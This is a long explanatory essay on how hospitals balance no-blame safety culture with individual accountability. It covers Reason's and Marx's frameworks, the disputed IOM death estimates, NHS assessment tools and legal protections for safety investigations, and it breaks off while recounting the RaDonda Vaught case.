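# Balancing no-blame safety culture with individual accountability in patient safety

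## How medicine moved from blaming clinicians to examining systems

Patient safety is the field that studies adverse events and tries to prevent them. An adverse event is harm caused by medical care rather than by the patient's illness. Some cannot be prevented, such as a bad reaction to an antibiotic in a patient with no known allergies. Others result from an error, which means that someone failed to carry out a plan as intended or used a plan that was wrong for its aim. People in the field have long disagreed about how a hospital should respond to the person who made the error.

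Until the 1990s, the usual response to a medical error was to correct or punish the clinician who made it. Reformers then pressed for a systems approach, which explains harm by the working conditions, equipment and procedures that make errors likely or let them reach the patient. The idea of a no-blame culture, a workplace norm that nobody punishes staff for making or reporting errors, grew alongside it. Critics later objected that this norm also protected clinicians who repeatedly broke safety rules, and leaders who let them. The compromise, usually called just culture, is a policy that excuses honest error but allows sanctions for reckless or persistently unsafe conduct.

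### Why punishment hid errors

In *Error in Medicine* (1994), Lucian Leape, a physician at the Harvard School of Public Health, described how American hospitals handled mistakes. He called their approach the perfectibility model, which assumed that doctors and nurses would make no mistakes if they were trained and motivated well enough. Those who did make one faced their colleagues' disapproval and, in the worst cases, a lawsuit from the patient. If a nurse gave a drug to the wrong patient, for example, the hospital would tell her to double-check identities in future or send her for retraining. Somebody might notice that she had an unusually heavy caseload that day, but managers were unlikely to ask whether heavy caseloads were causing other errors too, or why the hospital relied on one busy person's attention as the last safeguard.

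Leape thought that blaming clinicians kept hospitals from learning much about their errors, so the causes remained and other staff could make the same mistakes. Doctors learned in training that a mistake was a failure of character, so admitting one cost them their standing. It also exposed them to a lawsuit, and many kept quiet. Staff saw incident reports as a means of punishment and often did not file them.

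Some numbers fit this account. In research that Leape cited, only half of junior hospital doctors had discussed their most significant mistake with a senior physician. *To Err is Human* (2000), a report by the Institute of Medicine, an American health advisory body, described five hospital units where staff had reported only three of 54 adverse drug events. But fear of punishment is only one possible reason for so few reports. Staff cannot report harm they have not recognised, and computer searches of patient records have found many drug injuries that no clinician reported.

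Leape found a better test in aviation. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration set up a confidential scheme under which pilots and controllers who promptly reported a dangerous situation would escape penalty. Reports rose dramatically, to more than 5,000 a year. His medical example was anaesthesia, where deaths had fallen from one in 10,000–20,000 patients to fewer than one in 200,000 in little more than a decade. The aviation scheme is evidence that immunity increases reporting. Anaesthetists, however, reduced deaths through better monitoring, practice guidelines and safer equipment, which is evidence for redesigning systems but little evidence on whether hospitals should stop punishing people.

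Leape supported keeping discipline. He said that impaired or incompetent physicians can injure patients even in a well-designed system, and that hospitals need ways to identify and correct "egregious behaviors".

### Active failures and latent conditions

Much of the theory came from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, divided the causes of accidents into active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the patient, including slips, memory lapses, mistaken decisions and breaches of procedure. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and writers of procedures have built into the workplace, such as understaffing or an alarm nobody trusts, and they can lie dormant for years. Reason wanted organisations to concentrate on latent conditions because they can find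 and remove these before anyone is harmed, whereas the specific form of an active failure is hard to foresee.

James Reason's Swiss cheese model describes how individual errors and weaknesses in the system combine. Each of a hospital's defences, such as a pharmacist's check, a computer warning or a label, is a slice with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. One hole rarely matters because the next slice usually stops the error. A patient is harmed when holes in many slices briefly line up.

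*Preventing Medication Errors* (Institute of Medicine, 2007) describes a 1996 death in Denver that illustrates the model. A hospital decided to treat a day-old baby for syphilis because the mother had once had the disease. Her doctors could not easily confirm that she had already been treated, since she and the father spoke only Spanish. The order was for 150,000 units of benzathine penicillin, to be injected into muscle. The pharmacist, who did not know the drug well, misread the reference dose and then misread the order, partly because the "U" for units looked like an extra zero. She prepared 1.5 million units. The pharmacy had no consistent system of second checks, and its computer had no warning for excessive doses.

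The overdose came to 2.5 millilitres. Nurses give a newborn at most 0.5 millilitres per injection, so the baby would have needed five injections, and two nurses looked for a less painful way to give the drug. Their reference book did not mention this form of penicillin. The nurse practitioner took "benzathine" for a brand name and concluded that the drug could go into a vein, where it is lethal. Nurses could see the manufacturer's warning only by turning the syringe halfway round. After about 1.8 millilitres the baby stopped responding and staff could not revive the baby, and the autopsy found no syphilis.

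The volume of the dose shows how one failure can lead to another. At the concentration the pharmacy supplied, the dose on the original order was only 0.25 millilitres. The nurses could have given that in a single injection and would have had no reason to consider giving it intravenously.

A grand jury indicted three nurses for negligent homicide after a baby died. Two accepted legal sanctions before trial. The third pleaded not guilty, and the jury acquitted her after expert witnesses described more than 50 active and latent failures, most of them outside the nurses' control. The experts also claimed that the baby would have lived if any one of those failures had not occurred. That is easy to believe of the missing second check in the pharmacy, but probably not true of every failure on so long a list.

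### Error, violation, blame and accountability

A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually without any intention to cause harm. The nurse practitioner changed the route on purpose, but the hospital had never made clear whether nurse practitioners could alter an order, and she believed that a national protocol allowed it. On those facts, she made an error by carrying out a plan that was wrong for its aim. If she had known of a clear rule against the change, the same act would have been a violation, even though she meant well.

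Reason counts both as active failures, so his model alone cannot be used to decide who deserves blame, which is the judgement that a person did wrong and merits criticism or punishment. He recognised this, and argued that staff will report their errors only if they trust the organisation, which requires a shared understanding of which acts are blameless and which are blameworthy. Hospitals later wrote decision rules for making this distinction. Reason expected most acts to be blameless, citing a judgement that about 90 per cent of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were, but that figure should not be assumed to apply to hospital care.

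Accountability is wider than blame. It means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences, though the judge may decide that none are due, as the Denver jury did. It includes both answering for what happened and fixing what made it possible. In Denver the law required the nurses to answer, but only the manufacturer could move the warning on the syringe, and only the hospital's managers could hire a pharmacist trained in newborn care. The systems approach is strongest at fixing such causes. It offers less to parents who ask who will answer for their child's death, and much of the later criticism arose from this weakness.

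### *To Err Is Human* and its numbers

These ideas reached the public in November 1999, when the Institute of Medicine released *To Err Is Human*. The report estimated that medical errors killed at least 44,000 and perhaps as many as 98,000 patients in American hospitals each year. Even the lower figure exceeded the country's annual road deaths.

Both figures came from studies in which physicians read samples of old patient records and looked for injuries from treatment. The larger study, the Harvard Medical Practice Study, covered hospitals in New York State. Leape, Brennan and colleagues reported in *The Nature of Adverse Events in Hospitalized Patients* that its reviewers found disabling injuries from treatment in 1,133 of 30,195 records. A second team repeated the study in Colorado and Utah. The Institute then scaled the results up to the 33.6 million hospital admissions of 1997. Multiplying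 the published rates gives a rough check on the Institute's estimate.

| | New York, 1984 | Colorado and Utah, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Records in the sample | about 30,000 | 15,000 |
| Admissions with an adverse event | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Adverse events that ended in death | 13.6% | 6.6% |
| Adverse events due to error | 58% | 53% |
| Rates multiplied by 33.6 million admissions | about 98,000 deaths | about 34,000 deaths |
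| The Institute's estimate | 98,000 deaths | 44,000 deaths |

The New York column reaches the Institute's figure if fatal injuries were preventable as often as minor ones. The other column falls 10,000 short, so the Institute must have used another input. Sox and Woloshin (2000), in *How many deaths are due to medical error?*, checked the underlying papers and could not confirm either figure. They accepted the rates of adverse events but found weaker support for the claim that about half were preventable, because nobody had formally tested whether reviewers' judgements of preventability were reliable. The death toll had the weakest support.

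Part of the trouble is that the New York reviewers judged whether a reasonably avoidable error could have caused each injury, which is a much easier test to pass than whether the patient would have lived with better care. Three critics argued in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2000 that many of the patients were so ill that they would have died anyway. Leape, in *Institute of Medicine Medical Error Figures Are Not Exaggerated*, replied that the study had excluded the terminally ill. He had also examined the deaths that reviewers attributed to negligence, and in 86 per cent of them he judged the error a major factor rather than something that only hastened the death of someone already dying. He conceded that reviewers are quicker to see a mistake when they know the patient died, but thought that errors missing from the records more than made up for this. However, his 86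 per cent figure was unpublished, and he was defending his own study. Troyen Brennan, an investigator on both studies, thought the Institute's figures were inflated, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety.

The next year, Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer tested reviewers' judgments directly by having physicians assess 111 deaths at seven hospitals for US military veterans. KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes* reports that reviewers rated 22.7 per cent of the deaths as preventable with optimal care, but only 6 per cent as probably or definitely preventable. Reviewers of the same case often disagreed. This work produced an estimate of 5,000 to 15,000 deaths a year. According to *Preventable deaths due to problems in care in English acute hospitals* (2012), estimates for England varied even more, from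 840 to 40,000 a year, because earlier researchers there had counted adverse events without checking whether they contributed to the deaths.

The injury rates were reasonably reliable, but the estimate of 98,000 deaths was not. The case for redesigning systems did not depend on that estimate, but the estimate prompted Congress to open hearings within two weeks.

### What the reformers asked for

People often remember the report as a charter for no-blame medicine. Its authors did write that blaming an individual does little to prevent the next error, and they wanted non-punitive reporting inside hospitals. But the Institute of Medicine also asked for a good deal of compulsion:

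- a nationwide mandatory system for reporting deaths and serious harm to state governments, separate from voluntary and confidential schemes for lesser events;
- safety standards for hospitals, with named executives responsible for meeting them;
- periodic re-examination of doctors and nurses, and better ways for licensing bodies to find unsafe ones and act.

The report opposed shielding information about the most serious preventable injuries from public disclosure, and called for outside pressure strong enough to make errors costly to hospitals and clinicians. It also stated that punishment may be appropriate for deliberate wrongdoing. The 2009 call for sanctions against clinicians who ignore safety rules had more precedent in this report than the term "no-blame" suggests.

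Britain's counterpart, *An Organisation with a Memory* (Donaldson, 2000), followed within months and examined how the National Health Service could learn from its serious failures. Liam Donaldson was England's chief medical officer, and his expert group worked in the aftermath of scandals that included the deaths of children after heart surgery in Bristol and the murders committed by the family doctor Harold Shipman. System changes such as redesigned drug labels do not address deliberate killing like Shipman's. According to Hansard (2000), the official record of Parliament, the government accepted all the group's recommendations and planned mandatory reporting of errors and near misses by the end of 2001.

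The Institute had called for a 50 per cent cut in errors within five years. In *Five Years After To Err is Human*, Leape and Berwick judged progress slow, though they thought the Institute's report had "changed the conversation".

### How often hospitals harm patients now

*The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (Bates and colleagues, 2023) examined 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. It found at least one adverse event in 23.6 per cent of admissions, a preventable one in 6.8 per cent, and a preventable one that was serious or worse in 1 per cent.

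The first of those figures is much higher than New York's 3.7 per cent, but the two studies measured harm differently. The New York reviewers counted only injuries that lengthened the stay or left the patient disabled at discharge, while the Massachusetts team also counted milder harm and searched electronic records that hold far more detail. The comparison therefore cannot show whether patients became safer or less safe under the systems approach. The newer study does establish that preventable harm was still common almost two decades after the reforms began. It cannot show how much harm there would have been without them, or whether hospitals that stopped punishing errors did better than those that carried on, because the researchers did not compare the two groups.

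## Sorting honest errors from culpable conduct

A hospital that wants to excuse honest errors and still act against dangerous conduct needs a way to tell them apart. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, set out a method after rejecting two simpler policies. The first was to treat any serious lapse as grounds for dismissal. The English judge Lord Denning had ruled in 1978 that a single failure could justify dismissal in highly skilled jobs where the smallest slip can be disastrous. Reason replied that every pilot makes mistakes, so an airline that applied this rule consistently would have to dismiss them all. The second policy was a blanket amnesty, which he thought staff would find unjust because they usually know which colleagues habitually bend the rules and see them go unpunished.

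### Reason's culpability tree

His alternative was a decision tree, which assessors apply separately to each unsafe act that contributed to an accident or a serious near miss. The questions run roughly as follows:

1. Did the person intend both the action and its result? If so, this is sabotage or something like it, and probably more than an employer can deal with alone.
2. Had the person taken alcohol or an unauthorised drug? A medical reason for taking it reduces the blame.
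3. Did the person knowingly break a safe operating procedure? If so, assessors check whether the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct. Breaking a good procedure is a "possible reckless violation", while breaking a bad one is a "system-induced violation".
4. Would a comparable colleague have done the same? If so, the error is probably blameless. If not, assessors look for gaps in the person's training, selection or experience, and they consider negligence only when they find none.
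5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? This may call for retraining or a different job, but the error itself remains blameless.

A slip is more culpable if the person was knowingly breaking a procedure at the time, because they should have realised that this made a slip more likely.

The fourth question is the substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston. Assessors ask whether someone with similar qualifications and experience would probably have acted differently in the same position, given how events looked at the time. Reason suggested also asking peers of the person under review whether they could be sure they would not have made the same mistake. That is a much more lenient test, since few honest people could be sure.

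A person who fails the test is not necessarily culpable. A technician's faulty wiring helped to cause the Clapham Junction rail disaster in London, and a properly trained colleague would have done the job differently. But the technician had largely taught himself, with little supervision, so his error was system-induced.

Reason considered sabotage and the recreational use of drink or drugs at work plainly unacceptable. He left a grey area around drugs taken for a medical condition, both kinds of violation, and possible negligence. One of his examples was a Boeing 747 co-pilot who had been treating a tapeworm with unauthorised drugs that caused drowsiness. During the descent towards Nairobi in 1975, he misheard an instruction and set the autopilot to level out about 300 feet below the airfield. The captain recovered with little more than 200 feet to spare. Under the tree, taking such drugs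 is less blameworthy than drinking, but assessors still have to decide how much less.

### Marx's three categories

David Marx, an aircraft engineer who later trained as a lawyer, took up the same problem for hospitals in *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (2001). He compared three ways of deciding whom to discipline: by the harm that followed, by whether the person broke a rule, and by the risk the person chose to take.

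A hospital in Dallas judged its nurses largely by how much harm their errors did. It gave them penalty points for each medication error, and a nurse with more than 55 points could lose her job. An error that did no harm added 5 points, and one that killed the patient added 70. Any fatal error put a nurse over the limit, however careful she had been, while a drunk nurse might score fewer than 20 if her patient was lucky.

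Judging people by whether they broke a rule has a different drawback, because people can knowingly break a rule without seeing a serious risk. At one American airline, more than half of maintenance mishaps involved a knowing breach of company policy, and most of the breaches were shortcuts that had become normal without anyone noticing the danger. Marx expected that if employers punished every such breach, staff would report that they had followed the procedure. As an example of such a breach, he described a hospital worker who took a blood sample early in the morning from a patient annoyed by the bright lights. She knew that she had to label the tubes at the bedside, but she saw no serious risk in turning the lights off and labelling them at the nurses' station, where she picked up a stray tube by mistake. The patient had a bad reaction to the transfusion that followed.

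Marx preferred to judge people by the risk they knowingly took. His 2001 primer had four overlapping categories: human error, negligence, recklessness and knowing violation. People often credit it with three, a version he described in PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007). *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior*, an article from the American patient safety organisation ECRI, gives the fullest account of how managers should respond to each of the three.

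| Category | Meaning | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | An unintended slip, lapse or mistake | Console the person and redesign the system | Swapping two digits in a dose |
| At-risk behaviour | A choice whose risk the person does not see, or wrongly thinks insignificant or justified | Coach the person and remove whatever encourages the shortcut | Not checking a patient's identity because the nurse knows the patient |
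| Reckless behaviour | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Discipline | Operating while drunk |

At-risk behaviour is the important addition. Nurse managers told Marx it caused more harm than either of the other categories, and experienced staff are especially prone to it because their shortcuts have usually worked. Coaching means talking through the risk the person missed and finding out why the shortcut is tempting. ECRI warns managers against just repeating the policy, because people who take shortcuts generally know it already.

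The two schemes can give different answers. Suppose a nurse skips an effective check because she honestly thinks it is pointless. Under Reason's tree she has broken a good procedure, so assessors would have to consider whether she was reckless. Marx would have her manager coach her, because she did not see the risk.

### The NHS tools

The National Patient Safety Agency, a former NHS body, based an "incident decision tree" on Reason's work. NHS England's *A just culture guide* replaced that tree in 2018. The guide is still online, but NHS England has replaced it with the *Being fair tool*, published on 9 May 2025. AHCS's *NHS England launch “Being Fair” tool for fair responses to safety incidents* confirms the replacement. The NMC, which regulates British nurses and midwives, links employers to the new tool in *Promote a culture of openness and learning*.

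NHS England intended neither version for routine use because it thought singling out an individual after an incident was rarely right. The new tool mainly changes who decides and when. The 2018 guide supported a conversation between managers, whereas a member of the patient safety team and a member of the workforce team, which handles staffing, must use the new tool together. Hospitals may use it only after they have begun a systems-based review of the incident, and only if that review raises concerns about someone's conduct.

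The assessors begin with the substitution test, which comes near the end of Reason's tree. If comparable staff would have acted the same way, the review goes back to the system. If not, the assessors check whether the person had the same training as their peers, whether their background might explain the action, and whether supervision was adequate. They then apply a foresight test, checking whether an agreed protocol covered the action and whether staff could follow it in practice. They consider recklessness, wilful neglect and intent to harm only at the third step, followed by illness or substance use and then mitigating circumstances. Someone with no excuse after all these steps may face retraining, supervision or discipline. The assessors can continue past an early stopping point if they still suspect recklessness, wilful neglect or malice.

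This order makes assessors look at the ward before the person's motives. That seems sensible, because people who start by asking about intent may find it hard to pay attention to the equipment afterwards.

### A nurse, a faulty scanner and the wrong drug

On many wards, nurses scan a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the drug, and a computer warns them if the two do not match. Suppose the scanner often fails, and a nurse who knows that scanning is required skips it, picks up the wrong drug and gives it to the patient.

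Under Reason's tree, this counts as two acts. Skipping the scan was a violation, so assessors must next decide whether the procedure was workable. If the scanner fails so often that nurses cannot finish their rounds, the procedure was unworkable and the violation was system-induced. Picking up the wrong drug was a slip, but the nurse made it during a violation, so her blame for it also depends on whether the procedure was workable. The tree has no threshold for "workable". Assessors would want to know whether the scanner fails one time in three or one time in fifty, whether she tried it that day, and whether she could have checked the drug some other way.

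Under Marx's categories this is at-risk behaviour. Elite Learning's *National Nursing Ebook Continuing Education*, a course text for American nurses, uses almost the same case as its example and recommends coaching. The hospital would also have to fix the scanner, or the next nurse would be just as tempted. Assessors using the Being fair tool would probably stop at the foresight test, because a protocol existed but staff could not reliably follow it.

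If her colleagues all skip the scanner too, the case against her is even weaker, because she passes the substitution test. Her manager should then coach the whole ward. But the test compares people with local practice, so more unsafe behaviour passes where that practice is worse. Marx told PSNet that doctors on their rounds probably met hand-hygiene standards only about half the time, and that hospitals had come to accept behaviour that outsiders would call reckless.

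If someone had warned her, much depends on what they said. She would have learned nothing new from a reminder that the policy requires scanning. But if her manager had explained that a skipped scan had recently almost killed a patient, she could hardly say afterwards that she had not seen the danger, and skipping another scan would look much closer to recklessness. Even then, she might have thought the risk justified if the scanner had just failed again and a patient in pain was waiting.

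The trade article *3 Types of Misbehavior Determine When to Punish* lists earlier retraining among the factors managers may weigh when deciding on discipline. Reason was more lenient about people's records, though he had in mind absent-minded people more than habitual rule-breakers. A manager who issued the warning but left the scanner broken would also have to explain why it wasn't repaired.

The verdict should stay the same if the patient came to no harm, because the nurse made the same choice. In practice it often changes. Marx said that the attitude in some Minnesota hospitals had been "no harm, no foul". PSNet's *Making Just Culture a Reality*, an account from a health system in that state, describes staff frustration with leaders whose decisions seemed inconsistent. It recommends judging people's choices instead of the severity of the outcome.

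The tools can reduce this outcome bias once an assessment starts, but they have little effect on which cases people assess. Reason designed his tree for accidents and serious near misses, and the NHS tool is only for patient safety incidents. A nurse who skips the scanner and happens to pick up the right drug has taken the same risk as one who picks up the wrong drug, but probably nobody will hear about it. ECRI therefore wants managers to coach people whenever they see a shortcut, even if nothing has gone wrong.

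### Who draws the line

Assessors may also disagree about the same conduct. Marx's firm asked hospital staff to judge a nurse and a doctor who had each failed to clean their hands. He told PSNet that the staff's views on accountability were "radically different" in the two cases. He gave no figures, and he was comparing attitudes to two professions, so this does not show how often two trained assessors would disagree about the same nurse.

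Assessors would probably disagree fairly often, as Hayward and Hofer's reviewers did over preventable deaths. In the barcode case, they have to judge what the nurse believed about the risk when she skipped the scan, which is even harder to observe. She also has a strong reason to say she thought it was safe.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, has a more basic objection. Aveling, Parker and Dixon‐Woods (2015), in *What is the role of individual accountability in patient safety?*, report his criticism that these formulas assume some acts are culpable in themselves and that simple rules can separate acceptable from unacceptable conduct. If he is right, whoever judges the conduct creates that distinction, so it matters a great deal who the judge is.

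The designers of these tools chose different people to draw the line. Reason suggested a "jury" of the person's peers. Marx thought each organisation's culture would settle what counted as reckless, provided its leaders then enforced it. NHS England gives the decision to safety and workforce staff. Nurses who skip the scanner themselves would probably clear their colleague, while a manager expecting a complaint from the family might not. A prosecutor can later draw the line elsewhere, as happened to the nurses in Denver.

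None of these arrangements gives patients or families a vote. An article in HSJ, a magazine for British health managers, argued that a just culture has to be as fair to patients as to staff. NHS England has adopted part of Dekker's approach, which is to ask first who is hurt, what they need and who is responsible for meeting that need. This should help families get information and support, but the hospital still decides what happens to the nurse.

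### Whether staff expect fair treatment

Staff surveys roughly show how far employees trust their hospitals to be fair. Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, found that about 86 per cent of respondents to the 2025 NHS Staff Survey said their organisation encourages staff to report errors, near misses and incidents, but 41 per cent could not say with confidence that it treats the people involved fairly. Both figures had barely changed in four years. Not all of the 41 per cent claimed to have seen unfair treatment, and only 49 per cent of staff responded to the survey, according to NHS Providers' *NHS Staff Survey results 2025*.

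American results are similar. *Surveys on Patient Safety Culture (SOPS) Hospital Survey 2.0* (Tyler, Yalden and Fan, 2024) covers 445 hospitals, and AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores* reports 284,036 respondents. More than 80 per cent were positive about teamwork, but only 64 per cent were positive about whether leaders treat staff fairly after mistakes, support them and focus on learning. Hospitals choose whether to submit their results, as HASC's *June 1 to 19 Share Your SOPS Hospital Survey Results* (2026) explains, so the average may overstate how positive staff are.

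Neither survey compares hospitals that use a sorting tool with hospitals that do not. But the NHS had its just culture guide for almost all of those four years, and staff were about as doubtful at the end as at the start. The Being fair tool was only a few months old when staff answered the latest survey, so it is too soon to judge it from those results.

### What researchers saw in five hospitals

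Aveling and colleagues used ethnography to study how responsibility works in practice. They observed people at work for 664 hours over 132 days in five large teaching hospitals, three in England and two in low-income African countries, and interviewed 126 people, from midwives to senior managers. They spent 41 days at one English hospital but only six at another. This kind of study is much better for learning how things happen on a ward than how often they happen.

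The authors call tools such as Marx's "calculus-like" because an assessor enters facts about one person's act and reads off the response, as if the act could be understood apart from the place where it happened. They also object that the tools treat accountability only as a means to safety. In their view, expecting doctors and nurses to be good has value in itself.

Their observations suggest that some of the tools' questions are hard to answer. The foresight test assumes that staff know which protocol applies. The African hospitals often had no protocol, and the English ones had so many, changing so often, that staff said they could not keep up. Sometimes staff knew what to do but lacked the means. In one English hospital, staff needed to put a breathing tube into a child, but the only instrument they had for it was too big.

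The substitution test can excuse a failure when colleagues would have done the same. At one of the African hospitals, a very sick baby waited several hours for fluids and antibiotics. The junior doctor first said that the parents had not brought the drugs, and then that the drugs were out of stock. A senior doctor found them nearby within minutes. Staff there assumed that nothing was ever available, so another junior might well have given up too, and the test would then excuse both. Aveling and colleagues accept that this expectation shaped what the doctor did, but add that everyone who acts on such an expectation helps to sustain it.

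That is largely why they call moral responsibility "an irreducible element of professional practice". Part of what happened still depended on what somebody chose to do, however fully one describes the system. Staff in the African hospitals built their own breathing devices for newborns when there were too few machines, and English nurses rearranged their work to cover for missing colleagues. At another meeting, doctors discussed twins who had died of sepsis after the doctor on duty failed to turn up for the Sunday round. The senior doctor accepted that the system might have problems, but told the others, "you must do your part".

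The study makes a good case that individual effort and neglect affect patients. Whether the absent doctor deserved blame is a moral judgement that eyewitness evidence cannot settle, although few people would disagree with the senior doctor. The researchers did not test whether sanctions make wards safer. Some of their findings suggest that harsh treatment is dangerous, since African trainees who feared humiliation or corrupt prosecutions did not always record what had happened.

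They propose holding people accountable only if they knew the standard, were responsible for meeting it, and had enough freedom and resources to do so. The nurse with the faulty scanner meets the first two conditions but arguably not the third.

### The problem of many hands

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson called it "the problem of many hands" when so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. He was writing about government officials, but the description also fits hospitals well. Those who contributed to the patient getting the wrong drug include the nurse, the ward manager who put up with the scanner, the department that bought it, the company that made it and perhaps a pharmacy that stocked two similar packets side by side.

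They may all pass the substitution test, since another buyer would have chosen the same scanner to stay within budget and another manager would have had the same long list of repairs. Every individual verdict could be fair, and the scanner would still be failing. Thompson's answer was to look for people who contributed to the outcome without the excuse of ignorance or compulsion. Aveling and colleagues found that most staff contributed something to safety or harm, but that ignorance and compulsion were common and often valid excuses.

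Holding the whole hospital responsible solves only some of this. A hospital cannot redesign the equipment it buys, and its suppliers rarely coordinate with one another. Its improvements can even create risks elsewhere. If one hospital puts red labels on muscle relaxant syringes, its doctors may learn to rely on the colour and then make a mistake at the next hospital, where red means something else. Problems like this need common standards across the health service, like those that airlines and aircraft makers have agreed among themselves.

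People can also use the many hands involved as an excuse. Senior managers in the African hospitals said that regional or national authorities had refused them more staff, and English managers complained of targets and restrictions imposed from outside. Aveling and colleagues took these constraints seriously but warned against treating managers as part of "the system" and so exempting them from personal responsibility. The ward manager in the barcode case may have no money for a new scanner, but she can still find out how often the old one fails, report the failures to someone who has the money, and give her nurses another way to check the drug in the meantime.

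## Keeping safety investigations apart from discipline and prosecution

The nurse who skipped the faulty scanner knows best why she did it. She could tell an investigator that she had been skipping it for months, that most of the ward did the same and that her manager knew. But she may keep quiet if speaking could get her or her colleagues dismissed. Many health systems therefore separate safety investigations from disciplinary and legal ones. Safety investigators take her account in confidence and look for causes, while other people decide whether she deserves a sanction, using evidence they must gather themselves.

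Confidentiality covers only what she tells the safety investigators. Police, lawyers and employers can still get the patient's notes and the scanner's error log, and can interview her themselves. American law, England's national investigators and ordinary NHS hospitals differ mainly in how hard they make it to get her original statement.

### Privilege in the United States

The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 relies on patient safety organisations, which collect reports from several hospitals or other healthcare providers and look for patterns. The reports and analyses that a hospital prepares for such an organisation and sends to it are privileged, so with few exceptions nobody can subpoena them for a lawsuit or use them as evidence in court or before a licensing board. The organisation gives the hospital feedback, and anonymised data can go into national databases.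 Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses material that identifies people risks a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

Medical records and other original documents never qualify for this protection, and a hospital cannot make an existing document secret by submitting a copy as a safety report. HealthExec reports that federal officials issued 22 pages of guidance after finding that some providers had filed legally required records as safety reports and then claimed they were confidential.

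The nurse's managers can read her report, because the federal rules in the eCFR do not count sharing it with the hospital's workforce as disclosure. The Act bars the hospital from firing her or denying her promotion for reporting in good faith, but it gives her no immunity for skipping the scan. The hospital can also run a second inquiry into the same event.

The organisation holding the report may pass it to the police if it reasonably believes they need it to enforce the criminal law. Before the report can be used at a trial, a judge must examine it in private and find that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and has no reasonably available substitute. A detective might therefore learn of an offence from a safety report but still have to prove it from other evidence.

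### England's national investigators

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates incidents that may hold lessons for patient safety across England. Its investigators can enter hospitals, seize equipment and require people to answer questions. Refusing without a reasonable excuse is an offence, though nobody has to give an answer that might incriminate them. In return, the Health and Care Act 2022 forbids HSSIB to disclose the material it holds and stops most other bodies from using their own legal powers to obtain it. HSSIB's reports cannot assign blame, and they cannot name the staff involved without their consent. Courts and regulators cannot normally admit the reports as evidence. Anyone who receives a recommendation must reply in writing with what they propose to do.

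HSSIB's predecessor lacked this protection. The law firm Clyde & Co (2023) describes a case in which a court ordered the disclosure of evidence that midwives had given to that body, because their accounts were likely to be crucial to a factual dispute. Maternity investigations remained outside the new protection when the Act took effect. Medical Protection's *What does 'safe space' mean for safety investigations in the NHS?* puts the number of these investigations at about 1,000 a year.

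Schedule 14 of the *Health and Care Act 2022* lists the exceptions. HSSIB can share material where an investigation requires it, or to help prosecute people who lie to its investigators or leak protected evidence. It can also warn someone who can deal with a serious and continuing risk to patients. Otherwise, anyone who wants the material must persuade the High Court that the interests of justice outweigh any harm to patient safety and to future investigations, including the risk that witnesses will stop talking.

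There is no general exception for evidence of a crime. Suppose a surgeon tells HSSIB that he was drunk during an operation. If he is still operating, HSSIB can warn his employer. If he has retired, the police would probably need a High Court order to get the interview. According to the MDU Journal's *Safe spaces and the Health Services Safety Investigations Body*, the government originally wanted coroners to have access too, but the Medical Defence Union, which represents doctors, campaigned against this. The final list does not include coroners.

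Staff also have to trust the protection. Ministers planned to move HSSIB's work into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects and regulates hospitals. Patient safety managers objected that staff would be less willing to speak openly to a body that also regulates their employer. Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) reports that the government dropped the plan in October 2026.

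### The framework for NHS hospitals

Hospitals investigate most incidents themselves. NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* replaced the Serious Incident Framework of 2015, under which hospitals investigated incidents that crossed a threshold of seriousness. Hospitals now choose to investigate the incidents they could learn most from, with some exceptions. NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022) still requires them to fully investigate any death that was more likely than not due to problems in care. If they already understand a type of incident and are working to prevent it, they may record a new case and talk to those affected instead of investigating. An investigation should take no more than six months.

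Investigators use staff accounts, records and observations of everyday work to list contributing factors and safety actions. The hospital's leaders see the results and must be open about them with the local NHS body that oversees the hospital's services. Investigators may not assign blame, judge whether the harm was preventable or determine the cause of death. The framework keeps these questions separate from the safety investigation but creates no legal privilege.

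If staff using the Being fair tool suspect recklessness, wilful neglect or intent to harm, they may refer the person to a professional regulator or the police. The NMC expects a separate investigation into any concern about a nurse's fitness to practise. A memorandum between regulators, investigators and prosecutors applies when there is "reasonable suspicion" that a crime contributed to a death or life-changing harm, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Investigating healthcare incidents where suspected criminal activity may have contributed to death* (2024).

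The nurse's statement is therefore much safer with HSSIB than with her own hospital:

| Who wants her statement | US safety report | HSSIB interview | NHS hospital's investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her employer | Already has it, if she reported through the hospital | Only to address a serious continuing risk, or by High Court order | Already has it |
| Her regulator, for a disciplinary case | Only if every provider it identifies agrees | Normally only by High Court order | Can usually require it |
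| Prosecutors, for a trial | Only after a judge has examined it, or if every provider it identifies agrees | Normally only by High Court order | Can usually obtain it |
| A patient who sues | Only if every provider it identifies agrees | Only by High Court order | Can usually obtain it |

### RaDonda Vaught

In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, went to get a sedative for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. The prescription was for Versed, a brand of midazolam. Vaught typed "VE" into a computerised drug cabinet that listed drugs by their generic names, and could not find it. She used an override to search more widely and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. She missed several warnings, including one on the cap of the vial, and mixed the drug from a powder, although midazolam comes as a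 liquid. She gave the injection and left, and Murphey died the next day.

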